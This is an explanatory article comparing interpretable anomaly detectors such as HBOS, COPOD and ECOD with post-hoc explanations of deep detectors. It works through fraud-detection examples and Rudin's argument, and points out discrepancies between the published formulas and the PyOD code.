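# Interpretable anomaly detectors and after-the-fact explanation of deep ones: accuracy and trustworthiness compared

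## Anomaly scores and two ways to explain them

Anomaly detection is the search for records that differ sharply from most others in a dataset. Banks use it to catch stolen cards, and spacecraft engineers use it to find faulty sensors. No exact definition of an anomaly fits every use. *A Survey on Explainable Anomaly Detection* (Li, Zhu and van Leeuwen, 2023) uses an informal one from 1980: an observation so far from the rest that one suspects a different mechanism produced it. Many papers call anomalies "outliers".

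Most detectors work on a table with one row per record and one column per feature. The detector gives each row an *anomaly score*, a single number that is higher for more unusual records. For example, a bank's detector might give a score of 7.5 to a card payment of 38 euros made at 3:10 a.m. at a petrol station 900 kilometres from the cardholder's home. The score means little alone because every detector has its own scale, so the bank picks a threshold, say 6, and sends every payment above it to an analyst. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also delays more honest customers. In practice, the size of the team often determines the threshold. If the analysts can look at 200 payments a day, the bank sets the threshold so that about 200 payments a day exceed it.

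The analyst is needed because unusual cases are not necessarily fraudulent. *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (2015) describes the analyst's job as investigating which of the detector's statistical outliers matter. If the analyst knows what made the score high, the investigation can start there.

### Measuring a detector

The two usual measures of accuracy depend only on the order in which a detector ranks the records, not on the threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random anomaly scores above a random normal record. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a bank ranks ten payments, two of them fraudulent, and the frauds come first and fourth. There are 2 × 8 = 16 ways to pair a fraud with an honest payment. The top fraud outscores all eight honest payments and the other outscores six, so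 the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875.

Average precision reflects what an analyst sees when working down the same list. At each fraud, we calculate the share of payments so far that were fraudulent, then average these shares. Here they are 1/1 at the first fraud and 2/4 at the second, so the average precision is 0.75.

The two measures come apart when anomalies are rare, which is the normal situation. Imagine 10,000 payments with ten frauds among them, and a detector that puts 100 honest payments at the very top and all ten frauds right behind. Its AUROC is 0.99. Its average precision is about 0.05, and an analyst working down the list would clear a hundred innocent customers before meeting a single thief. (Random ordering would give an average precision of roughly 0.001, the share of frauds in the data, so the detector has still learned a good deal.)

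### Working without labels

Both calculations require labels showing which payments were fraudulent, and a bank that turns to anomaly detection often doesn't have them. The lack of labels affects how people train detectors.

In *unsupervised training*, the detector learns from unlabelled data that may already contain anomalies. This works as long as the anomalies are rare. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of 30 algorithms on 57 datasets, tested this assumption by duplicating the anomalies up to six times. At six copies, the median unsupervised method lost about 16% of its AUROC, while the scores of methods trained with labels hardly changed.

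In *one-class training*, the detector learns from normal records only. Someone has to confirm that those records are normal, which is a form of labelling. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) removed the known anomalies before fitting its unsupervised detectors and also used labels to choose their settings, and it acknowledges that such detectors are "not truly unsupervised". Some papers call one-class training "semi-supervised", whereas Han and colleagues mostly reserve that term for training with a few labelled anomalies. A detector's accuracy under one of these two kinds of training is weak evidence of its accuracy under the other.

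Most detectors have settings that greatly affect their performance, and these are hard to tune without labels, which would let the user try many settings and keep the best. The local outlier factor (LOF), for example, compares how crowded the data is around a record with how crowded it is around the record's neighbours, and the user has to choose how many neighbours to count. *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) cites a tenfold difference in performance depending on this number. It also cites a 37-fold difference between configurations of a robust autoencoder, a neural network that learns to copy its input and scores each record by how inaccurate the copy is.

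Without labels, one has to use substitute measures. *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025), which is about detecting faults from the interior sounds of electric cars, lists several, including the reconstruction error on held-out normal recordings. That measure is weak because a network that reconstructs everything well, including faults, would also score very well. Han and colleagues ran every algorithm at its default settings. They were surprised that some deep unsupervised detectors performed worse than much simpler ones, and attributed this to the difficulty of training and tuning deep detectors without labels.

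Checking the finished detector presents the same problem. *Unsupervised Outlier Detection in Audit Analytics* (2025) applied several detectors to US federal spending records, but the Treasury had supplied no labels, so it could not directly measure what share of the real anomalies they caught. Without labels, an auditor can still read the reasons behind individual scores and judge whether they make sense. Manning's *Explainable outlier detection*, a textbook chapter, extends this check to any detector, even one that can be tested on known outliers, and says it should be correct "for the right reasons".

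### Native and post-hoc explanations

The most common kind of explanation is a *feature attribution*, which gives each feature a share of the anomaly score. For the night-time payment, a score of 7.5 might be divided into 6.0 for the hour, 1.0 for the distance and 0.5 for the amount.

Such a list can be produced in two ways. Some detectors compute one term per feature, based on how rare each value is among past payments, and then add up the terms. Those terms are themselves the attribution, which is called a *native explanation*. COPOD and ECOD, which add up tail probabilities, work this way. Other detectors pass all the features through a function nobody can follow, and a separate method works out afterwards how much each feature mattered. This is called a *post-hoc explanation*. The best-known tool for it, SHAP, estimates each feature's effect by running the detector repeatedly on altered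 versions of the record. In *Witnesses Explain Anomalies*, Diop (2026) objects that SHAP and its relative LIME query the detector thousands of times per record and still only approximate it. Diop's own detector instead derives its attribution from the directions in feature space along which a record stands out, which it has to find anyway to score the record.

Some older methods need explaining from outside, as deep learning models do. Li and colleagues put Isolation Forest, a popular detector made of random decision trees, in this category with the neural networks. A forest is hard to read even though a single tree is easy.

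"Explainable" and "interpretable" don't reliably show which kind of explanation a paper means, so it is safer to check where the numbers come from. Li and colleagues use the words interchangeably, as they say most researchers in the field do. Sipple and Youssef (2022), in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, call explainability a task for the algorithm and interpretability a task for the human mind. Others reserve "interpretable" for models that people can read directly and "explained" for black boxes with a separate explanation added. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) makes this distinction and criticizes review papers for having "universally failed" to keep the two apart.

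### Faithful and still wrong

Li and colleagues use a card-fraud example to show two places where an explanation can fail. The bank wants to find people obtaining goods or money dishonestly, but its detector might actually pick up unusually large payments, or payments in places the customer has never been. The explanation for one alert might then be that the payment happened at midnight. These are three different accounts of what an anomaly is, and they need not agree.

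*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation agrees with what the detector computed, and *correctness* is how well it agrees with which features are really abnormal. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) makes a related distinction for models in general, between "descriptive accuracy", which is how well an interpretation captures what a model has learned, and how well the model predicts.

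The payment at the petrol station shows how an attribution can be faithful to the detector and still identify the wrong feature. Suppose the cardholder works nights and often buys things at three in the morning. The real sign of fraud is the distance, since the same card paid for groceries near home forty minutes earlier. But the bank's distance column also includes online shops, many with registered addresses far away, so 900 kilometres looks ordinary. It adds only 1.0 to the score, while the hour adds 6.0. The alarm is right, and an attribution that gives the hour as the main reason reports the score's makeup correctly. But the analyst who follows it will ring the customer, hear about the night shift and release the fraudulent payment.

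Suppose a post-hoc method attributed the score to the distance instead. The analyst would still stop the thief, but would also believe that the detector handles distance properly, so the flaw would remain and the bank would keep flagging night workers. Li and colleagues warn that a detector can find true anomalies by relying on spurious patterns. They call this Clever Hans, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

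So it makes sense to put three questions to any method that claims to explain an anomaly score.

1. Are the parts of the explanation quantities the detector itself computes?
2. Can a person read and check each part?
3. Do the parts point at the features that are really abnormal?

An explanation is faithful if the detector computes its score from the parts listed, at least as far as those parts make up the whole score. It may still be unreadable, since a neural network's inner values are also quantities it computes, and nobody can do much with ten thousand of them. To check an explanation that says the hour was rare, an analyst should be able to count how many past payments fell at that hour. Whether an explanation identifies the abnormal features is the hardest question to answer, because it requires labels for which columns were wrong as well as which rows, and these are even scarcer than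 fraud labels.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for native explanations in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2019. She writes about supervised prediction in areas such as parole and credit, where past outcomes are recorded, not about anomaly detection. She defines a black box as a function that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. Her case against explaining such models instead of building readable ones has five premises.

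The premise that has drawn the most attention is Rudin's claim that it is a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. She holds that on structured data (tables whose columns have a natural meaning), deep networks and large tree ensembles often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules, once the columns are well prepared. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but being able to read the models exposed errors in the data and led to significant improvements. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring contest asked for a black box plus an explanation, and a readable additive model performed as well as the black boxes.

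Rudin also offers a reason to expect this. If many different models perform about equally well on the data (she calls these a Rashomon set), at least one of them is probably simple. She accepts that the choice of algorithm does matter for raw images and sound, but thinks interpretable models can compete there too.

A post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to a black box, because an explanation that matched it everywhere would be the model itself and make the black box unnecessary. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the user cannot tell which ones. Even an explanation that closely matches the model's outputs may compute them differently. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a secret score for the risk of reoffending, with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.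 Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal record, so the approximation could fit well even if COMPAS never used race. This argument applies most strongly to explanations that are themselves stand-in models. An attribution for a single payment makes a narrower claim, which may be true while leaving out nearly everything else about the function the model computes.

That omission is her third complaint. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier but don't show how the classifier used them, so the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" can look almost the same.

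Her fourth premise concerns knowledge from outside the database. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who cannot see inside the score has no principled way to add it. The fraud analyst is better off if the score is a plain sum. On learning that the customer works nights she can strike out the 6.0 for the hour, which leaves 1.5, well under the threshold. (In the case above that would let the thief go, so readable parts do not rescue a badly built column. They do show that distance contributed only 1.0, which ought to make her suspicious.)

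Finally, complicated systems are more prone to human error. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If each of 130 inputs independently has a 1% chance of being mistyped, the chance of at least one mistake on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Explaining a black box with a second model also means that both models may need debugging when something goes wrong.

Rudin grants that interpretable models can take more work and expertise to build, and that some field might need a black box, though she had not found one that did. She suggests a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

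### The case for explaining strong black boxes

Later evidence is mixed on whether readable models can match the accuracy of black boxes. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a study of 16 pharmaceutical classification tasks in which readable models lost only a limited amount of accuracy, and another, in policy settings, that found no direct trade-off. But the best black boxes for tabular data have improved since 2018. The supervised benchmark *TabArena* (2025) includes the explainable boosting machine, a readable model that adds up one curve per feature and some for pairs of features. Its best Elo rating was 1292, against 1569 for the leading model, which would win about five in six comparisons between them under the usual Elo formula. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the benchmark's top ten now consists entirely of pretrained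 tabular networks and heavily optimised automatic systems.

However, Elo counts wins and not how large they are. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) measured the gap on 13 real datasets. Four kinds of black box averaged an AUROC of 0.917, and a readable additive model reached 0.900. Whether a gap of 0.017 is large depends on how much harm a missed case does. The choice of readable model also matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen of them on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification, so a bank that rejects readable models after trying only one has not really tested Rudin's claim.

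Selbæk and Hammer then asked how much of a black box its explanation conveys. They averaged the SHAP attributions into one curve per feature, added the curves up, and used the sum as a predictor, which scored 0.895. They conclude that their results "lean the other way" from Rudin, towards keeping the accurate black box and explaining it, with little loss of what the readable model would have shown. They add that this does not settle the debate, which also depends on things like auditability. In their results, however, the black box beats the additive model because it uses interactions between features, which a sum of single-feature curves cannot express. The explanation therefore conveys nearly everything except the interactions, which were the reason to use a black box. This is a serious gap for anomaly detection, since some frauds consist of values that are each ordinary and only strange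 in combination.

A different defence is that post-hoc explanations can be useful even though they are approximate. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that we rely on human experts' explanations even though these often fail to match how the experts really reached a judgement. Scientists also learn from idealised models they know to be false. Hatherley and colleagues judge explanations by whether people do better with them than without them, and sometimes people do. In one study they cite, radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they also saw saliency maps. They acknowledge contrary results, including cases where explanations made the human-machine team worse or increased blind reliance on the machine. They respond that human explanations carry these risks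 too, and that the risks can be reduced, for instance by having clinicians commit to a judgement before they see the system's.

The two sides partly have different uses in mind. A rough indication of which column raised the score may be enough for someone deciding about one payment, but someone deciding whether to keep the detector needs to know what it computes. Rudin's point about faithfulness is hard to dismiss in that second case.

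Rudin's proposed rule is harder to apply to anomaly detection because it assumes that one can compare the accuracy of a readable model and a black box. A bank without fraud labels cannot make that comparison on its own data. It has to rely on results from labeled benchmarks and hope that its own anomalies resemble the ones in them.

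## Detectors that add up tail probabilities: COPOD and ECOD

In COPOD and ECOD, each feature's term in a record's score depends on the share of records with a value at least as extreme, and a smaller share gives a larger term. An analyst can check any term by sorting that feature's column and counting those records.

### HBOS, the forerunner

Scoring each feature separately and adding up the results is an older idea than COPOD and ECOD. *Histogram-based Outlier Score (HBOS)* (Goldstein and Dengel, 2012) introduced a detector for datasets too large for the nearest-neighbour methods then in common use, whose running time grows with the square of the number of records. HBOS draws a histogram for each feature and scales it to give its tallest bar a height of 1. A record's score is the sum of log(1/height) over the bars it falls into. A payment that falls into the tallest bar of every histogram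 scores 0. If its amount falls into a bar one fiftieth as high, the amount adds log 50, or 3.91 (all logarithms in this section are natural). On a million records with 15 features, HBOS took 38 seconds and LOF took almost 24 hours.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the heights, which is only correct if the features are independent, meaning that knowing one value doesn't help predict the others. Goldstein and Dengel state this assumption and concede that HBOS cannot model dependencies between features. HBOS also did badly on a dataset of "local" anomalies, which are unusual only compared with their near neighbours. Its AUROC there was 0.765, against 0.988 for LOF.

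HBOS requires the user to choose the number of histogram bars. Goldstein and Dengel suggest the square root of the number of records as a rule of thumb. Two values in the same bar get the same score, even if one is much further out. COPOD and ECOD use tail probabilities instead, which don't require bars.

### The algorithm

*COPOD* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) and *ECOD* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) each describe a detector with no settings to choose and nothing to train.

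1. For each feature, count the share of records with a value this low or lower (the left tail probability) and the share with a value this high or higher (the right tail probability). The record itself counts in both, so neither share can be zero.
2. Calculate the skewness of each feature, which is negative if the long tail is on the left and positive if it is on the right.
3. Take the negative logarithm of every tail probability, so that rare values give large numbers.
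4. Add these up over the features in three ways: using all the left tails, using all the right tails, and using for each feature the tail that its skewness points to.
5. The anomaly score is the largest of the three totals.

In symbols, let *L*ⱼ and *R*ⱼ be the left and right tail probabilities of feature *j*, and let *S*ⱼ be *L*ⱼ if the skewness is negative and *R*ⱼ otherwise. Then

score = max( −Σ log *L*ⱼ, −Σ log *R*ⱼ, −Σ log *S*ⱼ ).

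The skewness is the average cubed distance from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Cubing keeps the sign and exaggerates large distances. Take five payments of 10, 10, 20, 20 and 90 euros. Their mean is 30, the cubed distances average 39,600, and the cube of the standard deviation is about 39,000, so the skewness is about 1.02. Because it is positive, the long tail is on the right, and the detector will treat large payments rather than small ones as suspicious.

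Skewness helps choose which tail to score, and an illustration in the ECOD paper shows why this matters. It has 180 normal points bunched in the top right corner of a square and 20 outliers scattered over the rest. Nearly all the outliers have low values. Scoring by the left tails finds them, scoring by the right tails flags the upper edge of the normal group instead, and averaging the two finds only about half. Both features have their long tail on the left, so skewness correctly selects the left tail. The choice is still a guess, because a feature can have a long tail of harmless high values and a few faulty low ones.

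Suppose a bank has 200 payments with three features, each of which has a long right tail. One payment has the largest amount. Its distance from the cardholder's home is ordinary, since 80 payments, including this one, were made at least as far away. The total spent on the card that day is the fourth highest.

| Feature | Payments at least as high | Right tail probability | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
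| Amount | 1 of 200 | 0.005 | 5.30 |
| Distance | 80 of 200 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| Spent that day | 4 of 200 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| Total | | | 10.13 |

The left tails add up to only about 0.52, because hardly any payments are higher than this one in amount or daily spending. The third total uses the right tail for every feature because of the skewness, so it is also 10.13, which becomes the score.

### What 4.61 is a threshold for

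Both papers suggest 4.61 as a possible threshold. It applies to a single feature's score and equals −log 0.01, the score of a value that only 1% of records reach. In the example, the amount scores above this threshold, but the day's spending scores 3.91, below it, although only 2% of payments were as high.

The total of 10.13 isn't comparable with 4.61, because totals grow with the number of features, even for ordinary records. A value in the middle of its column has a tail probability of about 0.5 and adds 0.69, so a record in the middle of all seven columns totals 4.85. In a dataset with 30 features, a total of 10.13 would be very low.

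The threshold also needs care when there are many features. A value in either tail can score above 4.61, so about 2% of records do in any one feature. With 30 independent features, about 45% of records (1 − 0.98³⁰) exceed it in at least one, so a single high feature is weak evidence of an anomaly.

In the COPOD paper, Li and colleagues compare the calculation to an "anomalous p-value", a p-value being the chance of a result at least this extreme if nothing unusual is going on. The comparison is loose. Multiplying 0.005, 0.4 and 0.02 gives 0.00004, or one in 25,000. If the features are independent, this is the chance that a payment is at least as high in all three, but it leaves out payments that are just as unusual overall with a different mix of values. When those are included, the chance that the three right-tail terms add up to 10.13 or more is about 0.0025, or one in 400. Li and colleagues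 rightly advise using the scores only to compare records.

### The copula that drops out

Because of how it is derived, COPOD does not account for dependence between features, even though the "COP" in its name stands for copula, a function that describes that dependence.

Sklar's theorem, which the mathematician Abe Sklar published in 1959, separates a joint distribution into two ingredients. Let *F*(*x*₁, …, *x*_d) be the probability that every feature is at or below the given value at the same time, and let *F*₁, …, *F*_d be the distributions of the single features. The theorem guarantees that some copula *C* exists with

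*F*(*x*₁, …, *x*_d) = *C*(*F*₁(*x*₁), …, *F*_d(*x*_d)).

If the features are continuous, there is only one such copula. The single-feature distributions turn each value into its percentile, and the copula *C* contains all the information about how the percentiles depend on one another.

The share of payments in the lowest 10% for both amount and distance depends on how the two features are related. If they are independent, the copula multiplies the two shares, and 1% of payments are this low in both. If distance always rises with amount, 10% are. If distance always falls as amount rises, none are. The single-feature shares are 10% in all three cases.

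COPOD's derivation starts out with a real copula. Its empirical version is the share of records that are at or below the given record in *every* feature simultaneously. For each record this is a yes-or-no question, which one can write as a product of ones and zeros, one for each feature. So far the derivation is exact. But in equation 9, Li and colleagues replace the average of these products with the product of the averages:

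*C*(*u*₁, …, *u*_d) ≈ P(*U*₁ ≤ *u*₁) × … × P(*U*_d ≤ *u*_d).

The two sides are equal if the features are independent, but can otherwise differ greatly. If one payment in a set of ten is both the smallest and the closest to home, only that payment is at or below its values in both features, so the left side is 0.1. The right side is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. Equation 10 then takes logarithms of the product that has replaced the copula. Because percentiles are evenly spread between 0 and 1, each P(*U*ⱼ ≤ *u*ⱼ) equals *u*ⱼ, and the result is −Σ log *u*ⱼ, the sum of single-feature terms from the algorithm above.

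Li and colleagues introduce this step while discussing high-dimensional data and don't mention independence there. But in the ECOD paper, they drop the copula and write the joint distribution as a product "as a simplifying assumption". They call the assumption strong and leave the relations between features to future work.

Multiplying single-feature shares is practical because each one remains easy to estimate however many features there are, while the joint share becomes hard to estimate. With 20 independent features, only about one record in a million is at or below the middle value in all of them. In a table of 200 records, a typical record would therefore have no other record at or below it in every feature, and its joint share would be 1/200, the same as for nearly every other record. Li and colleagues make the related point that estimates of the joint distribution improve more slowly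 with more data as the number of features rises.

However, the detector cannot find dependence anomalies, which are records whose values are each ordinary but whose combination is rare. It also counts the same evidence twice if two columns carry the same information. If the bank stores each amount in both euros and dollars, the largest payment gets 5.30 for each column, as if it were unusual in two separate ways. Real tables rarely contain such obvious duplicates, but many have columns that nearly repeat each other.

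### What the two papers found

Li and colleagues compared COPOD with nine other detectors, including HBOS, LOF and Isolation Forest, on 30 public datasets. They fitted each detector on 60% of the records, tested it on the other 40%, and averaged the results of ten trials. COPOD's average AUROC was 0.8247 and its average precision 0.5649. Isolation Forest came second with 0.8092 and 0.5376. COPOD had the best AUROC on 12 of the datasets.

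ECOD again came first, against eleven other detectors on what appear to be the same 30 datasets, with Isolation Forest second. Its AUROC is 0.824 in one table and 0.825 in another, and its average precision is 0.564 or 0.565, compared with 0.509 for HBOS. Li and colleagues attribute ECOD's advantage over HBOS to the fact that it doesn't group values into histogram bars. Grouping, they argue, hides the differences between values in the same bar, and the number of bars is hard to choose without labels.

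The two papers' results are close because the algorithms they print match in all five steps, including the treatment of features whose skewness is exactly zero. But the numbers agree more closely than a shared algorithm would explain. When Li and colleagues compared different choices of tail, COPOD's average AUROC was 0.5061 with left tails only, 0.7148 with right tails only, 0.7818 with the average of both and 0.8247 with skewness. The figures for ECOD are 0.506, 0.714, 0.781 and 0.824, the same numbers cut off after three decimals. The largest run-time test, with a million records and 10,000 features, took 5376.5937 seconds for COPOD and 5376.593 for ECOD. Two separate runs of an hour and a half would hardly agree to the thousandth of a second, so the papers very probably report the same measurements, and ECOD's results do not independently confirm COPOD's.

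It is also unclear which formula produced the 0.8247. The COPOD paper reports that figure both for the version that uses only the skewness-chosen tails and for the finished detector, which takes the largest of three totals. These are different calculations, so it would be odd for them to have identical averages in both AUROC and average precision.

Using only left tails did about as well as guessing, so on average the outliers in these datasets are not unusually low values. Choosing the correct direction raised AUROC by about 0.11 over using right tails everywhere.

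The 30 datasets are an uneven sample. Several sets of original data appear twice, in versions where different researchers kept different rows and columns. According to the ECOD paper's list, outliers make up more than 30% of the records in ten of the datasets, although anomalies are usually supposed to be rare. Tests by other researchers on more varied data are a better guide to accuracy.

ECOD did worst where outliers were not in the tails. On the Ionosphere data its AUROC was 0.831, against 0.927 for a nearest-neighbour method, and on the Speech data it was 0.485, slightly worse than guessing (though the best of the twelve methods reached only 0.627). Li and colleagues plotted both datasets in two dimensions and found the outliers mixed in with the normal points. They think an outlier is unlikely to resemble normal points in every feature, but that depends on the application, since a careful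 thief would try to make each value look ordinary.

They also acknowledge that ECOD is not designed for features with several peaks, where an unusual value can lie between the peaks. The hour of a payment can be such a feature. Suppose many customers pay for taxis just after midnight and almost nobody pays between two and five. HBOS, with narrow enough bars, would give a payment at 3:10 a.m. a high score. But ECOD counts all the taxi payments as "this early or earlier", so the 3:10 payment's left tail probability might be 0.1, which adds only 2.30 to its score.

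### The Dimensional Outlier Graph

To explain a score, Li and colleagues plot each feature's contribution in a Dimensional Outlier Graph. The features are along the bottom, and the height of each point is that feature's negative log tail probability, using whichever tail gives the larger number. (The COPOD paper leaves out the minus sign in this formula, which taken literally would pick the least extreme tail.) In the published example, two lines help the reader judge the heights. One marks the 99th percentile of each feature's scores, and the other marks the 65th, because about 35% of the records in that dataset are outliers.

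The example comes from breast cancer diagnosis. The physician William Wolberg examined cell samples under a microscope and rated nine features by eye, from 1 (normal) to 10 (most abnormal), according to the University of Wisconsin's *Wisconsin Breast Cancer Database (WBCD)* (1991). The dataset has 699 samples, of which 683 are complete. Li and colleagues show the graph for sample 70, a malignant sample that the detector had flagged. Three features reach the 99% line: uniformity of cell size (feature 2), single epithelial cell size (feature 5), and mitoses (feature 9), a measure of how many cells are dividing.

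Both papers use this same sample as their only evidence that the explanations are good. Neither reports a test with physicians or a comparison with features that an expert had marked as abnormal. A single case chosen by the authors is not enough to estimate how often the graph identifies the right features.

Readers can check this case against the raw data, which Rasool reproduces in *Add breast cancer dataset*. With the incomplete samples removed, the 70th has ratings of 6, 10, 2, 8, 10, 2, 7, 8 and 10. The three features that Li and colleagues name are the three rated 10. A count over all 683 samples gives their contributions.

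| Feature | Rating | Samples rated as high | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Uniformity of cell size | 10 | 67 | 2.32 |
| 5. Single epithelial cell size | 10 | 31 | 3.09 |
| 9. Mitoses | 10 | 14 | 3.89 |

None of them reaches 4.61. Feature 2 touches the 99% line even though almost one sample in ten has the same rating. Ten is the highest possible rating, so all 67 samples with that rating share the top score, and the line cannot be higher than that score. On a scale with only ten steps, a value that touches the 99% line can be much more common than the "one in a hundred" that readers may infer from the percentage next to the line.

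For sample 70, marginal adhesion (feature 4) is also above the lower line, although Li and colleagues write that all the other features stay below it. Only 84 of the 683 samples have a rating of 8 or more for this feature, which puts sample 70 in the top eighth. The feature's contribution of 2.10 is not far below feature 2's and well above the line, which 65% of samples fall below.

The paper's medical interpretation of the graph is also flawed. It takes the high rating for mitoses to mean that the cells are more likely to reproduce by mitosis than by meiosis. Breast cells never divide by meiosis, which produces only eggs and sperm. A high rating means that many cells are dividing. The detector correctly identified the rating as rare, but a transparent score cannot prevent people from misinterpreting what the rating means.

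The most interesting thing about sample 70 may be a mismatch between its cell size and cell shape ratings, which the graph doesn't show. The two ratings usually go together in this dataset. Of the 67 samples rated 10 for uniformity of cell size, 55 are rated 8 or more for uniformity of cell shape. Sample 70 is rated 2 for shape, and it is the only one of the 67 rated that low. This mismatch is a dependence anomaly in the paper's own example. In the graph, the shape rating contributes about 0.7 and looks ordinary, because about half of all samples are rated 2 or higher.

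The dataset is also unusually favourable to the method. On Wolberg's scale, higher ratings are more abnormal in every column, so adding them up makes sense. Most tables don't have an expert's judgement built into their columns in this way. According to the University of Wisconsin's description, a simple weighted sum of the nine ratings, with weights fitted to labelled samples, tells benign from malignant with 97.7% accuracy.

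### Do the parts add up to the score?

The parts of a native explanation should sum exactly to the score, but in the published version of COPOD and ECOD they don't always. The score is the largest of three totals, each of which uses one rule for choosing tails across all the features. The graph uses the larger tail for each feature separately, so its heights can add up to more than the score, but never less.

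This makes no difference for the payment that scored 10.13, because the right tail is larger for all three features. But another payment could have the largest amount of the 200 and the shortest distance from home. We leave out the third feature in this example, and the other two both have a long right tail.

The amount has a right tail probability of 0.005 and a left one of 1, so it adds 5.30 to the right total and nothing to the left. The distance has the reverse probabilities, so it adds 5.30 to the left total and nothing to the right. All three totals are 5.30, which is therefore the published score. The graph would show two features at 5.30 each, for a sum of 10.60, twice the score.

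One could repair the graph by showing only the terms of the highest total. Here that would be misleading, because the right total attributes everything to the amount, the left total attributes everything to the distance, and the two totals are tied. The problem is in the score itself, since a payment with the same record amount and an exactly average distance would get 5.30 + 0.69 = 5.99, more than the payment that is extreme in both features.

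Most users never meet this problem, because they run the code in PyOD, a free Python library of anomaly detectors, which calculates the scores differently. For COPOD, Li and Zhao's *Source code for pyod.models.copod* takes, for each feature, the larger of the skewness-chosen term and the average of the left and right terms, then adds up the results. For ECOD, Li and Zhao's *Unsupervised Outlier Detection Using Empirical Cumulative Distribution Functions (ECOD)* takes the larger of the left and right terms for each feature and adds those up, so the same payment has three different scores.

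| Version | Amount | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both papers | 5.30 in the graph | 5.30 in the graph | 5.30 |
| COPOD in PyOD | 5.30 | 2.65 | 7.95 |
| ECOD in PyOD | 5.30 | 5.30 | 10.60 |

In both PyOD versions, the graph uses the same numbers that the code adds up, so the explanation is exact. The PyOD version of ECOD also correctly ranks the doubly extreme payment above the one with an average distance. But it makes almost no use of skewness, because the term chosen by skewness is one of the two tails and so can't exceed the larger one. If a feature's skewness is exactly zero, though, the code adds both tails together.

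In this version, the code chooses the tail that adds more to the total for each feature, which gives the highest possible total. The ECOD paper rejects trying every combination of left and right tails because *d* features have 2^*d* combinations, but this objection is mistaken if the aim is the highest total, since finding it doesn't require trying them all.

Hellsice (2024) noticed the mismatch and asked on PyOD's issue tracker, in *ECOD and COPOD decision functions switched*, whether someone had swapped the two formulas. A contributor agreed that there seemed to be some mix-up. A swap would not explain the mismatch, since neither line of code matches the formula that both papers print. A result for "COPOD" or "ECOD" may therefore refer to the published formula or to the code, and readers have to check which.

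PyOD also adds new records to the training data before scoring them and then recalculates all the tail probabilities, so a record's score depends on what else is in the batch. If the bank has trained on 200 payments and a larger one arrives on its own, it is the highest of 201 and its amount adds 5.30. But if it arrives with 99 others that are larger still, perhaps because a gang is emptying accounts that day, then 100 of 300 payments are at least as high, and its amount adds only 1.10. An analyst who later wants to verify an explanation by counting needs to know which payments were in the batch.

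## Probabilistic models that keep the dependence between features

COPOD and ECOD miss dependence anomalies because they score each feature separately. A model of how the features vary together can find these anomalies. But its score depends on combinations of features and has no obvious term for each one, so someone has to decide how to divide the score among them.

### Two records with equally extreme values

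Suppose a factory has two thermometers on the same pipe. Each thermometer's readings follow a normal distribution, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The two sets of readings have a correlation of 0.95 because the thermometers measure nearly the same temperature. In one record, both readings are a fairly hot 1.5. In another, the first reading is 1.5 and the second is a fairly cold −1.5.

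About 6.7% of readings are 1.5 or higher and about 6.7% are −1.5 or lower, so all four values have a tail term of −log 0.067, or 2.71. In the first record both values are in the right tail, and the ECOD score is the right-tail total of 5.41. In the second record the values are in opposite tails, so the left and right totals are each 2.78, with 2.71 from one value and 0.07 from the other. The third total, which uses the tail selected by each column's skewness, reaches 5.41 only if the sample happens to be skewed slightly right in the first column and slightly left in the second. The formula that Li and colleagues published can therefore score the second record as high as the first, but never higher.

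The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a record is from the mean while allowing for correlation. Its square is

*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*),

where *x* is the record, *μ* holds the feature means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds each feature's variance and how strongly each pair varies together. For two standardised features with correlation *ρ*, Σ has 1 on the diagonal and *ρ* elsewhere. Its inverse has 1/(1 − *ρ*²) on the diagonal and −*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*²) elsewhere, so multiplying out gives

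*D*² = (*x*₁² − 2*ρx*₁*x*₂ + *x*₂²) / (1 − *ρ*²).

With *ρ* = 0.95, the denominator is 0.0975. The record with two hot readings gets (2.25 − 4.275 + 2.25)/0.0975, or 2.31. The record with one hot and one cold reading gets (2.25 + 4.275 + 2.25)/0.0975, or 90.

The gap is so large because the two readings rarely differ by much. Their difference has a variance of 2 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.1, so its standard deviation is 0.316. A difference of 3 is 9.5 standard deviations, and the square of that is 90.

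According to Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, a common cutoff on the squared Mahalanobis distance for normally distributed data is the value that 97.5% of records fall below, which is 7.38 for two features. They also warn that outliers in the training data distort the estimates of *μ* and Σ. A popular remedy is to estimate both from the most tightly packed part of the data.

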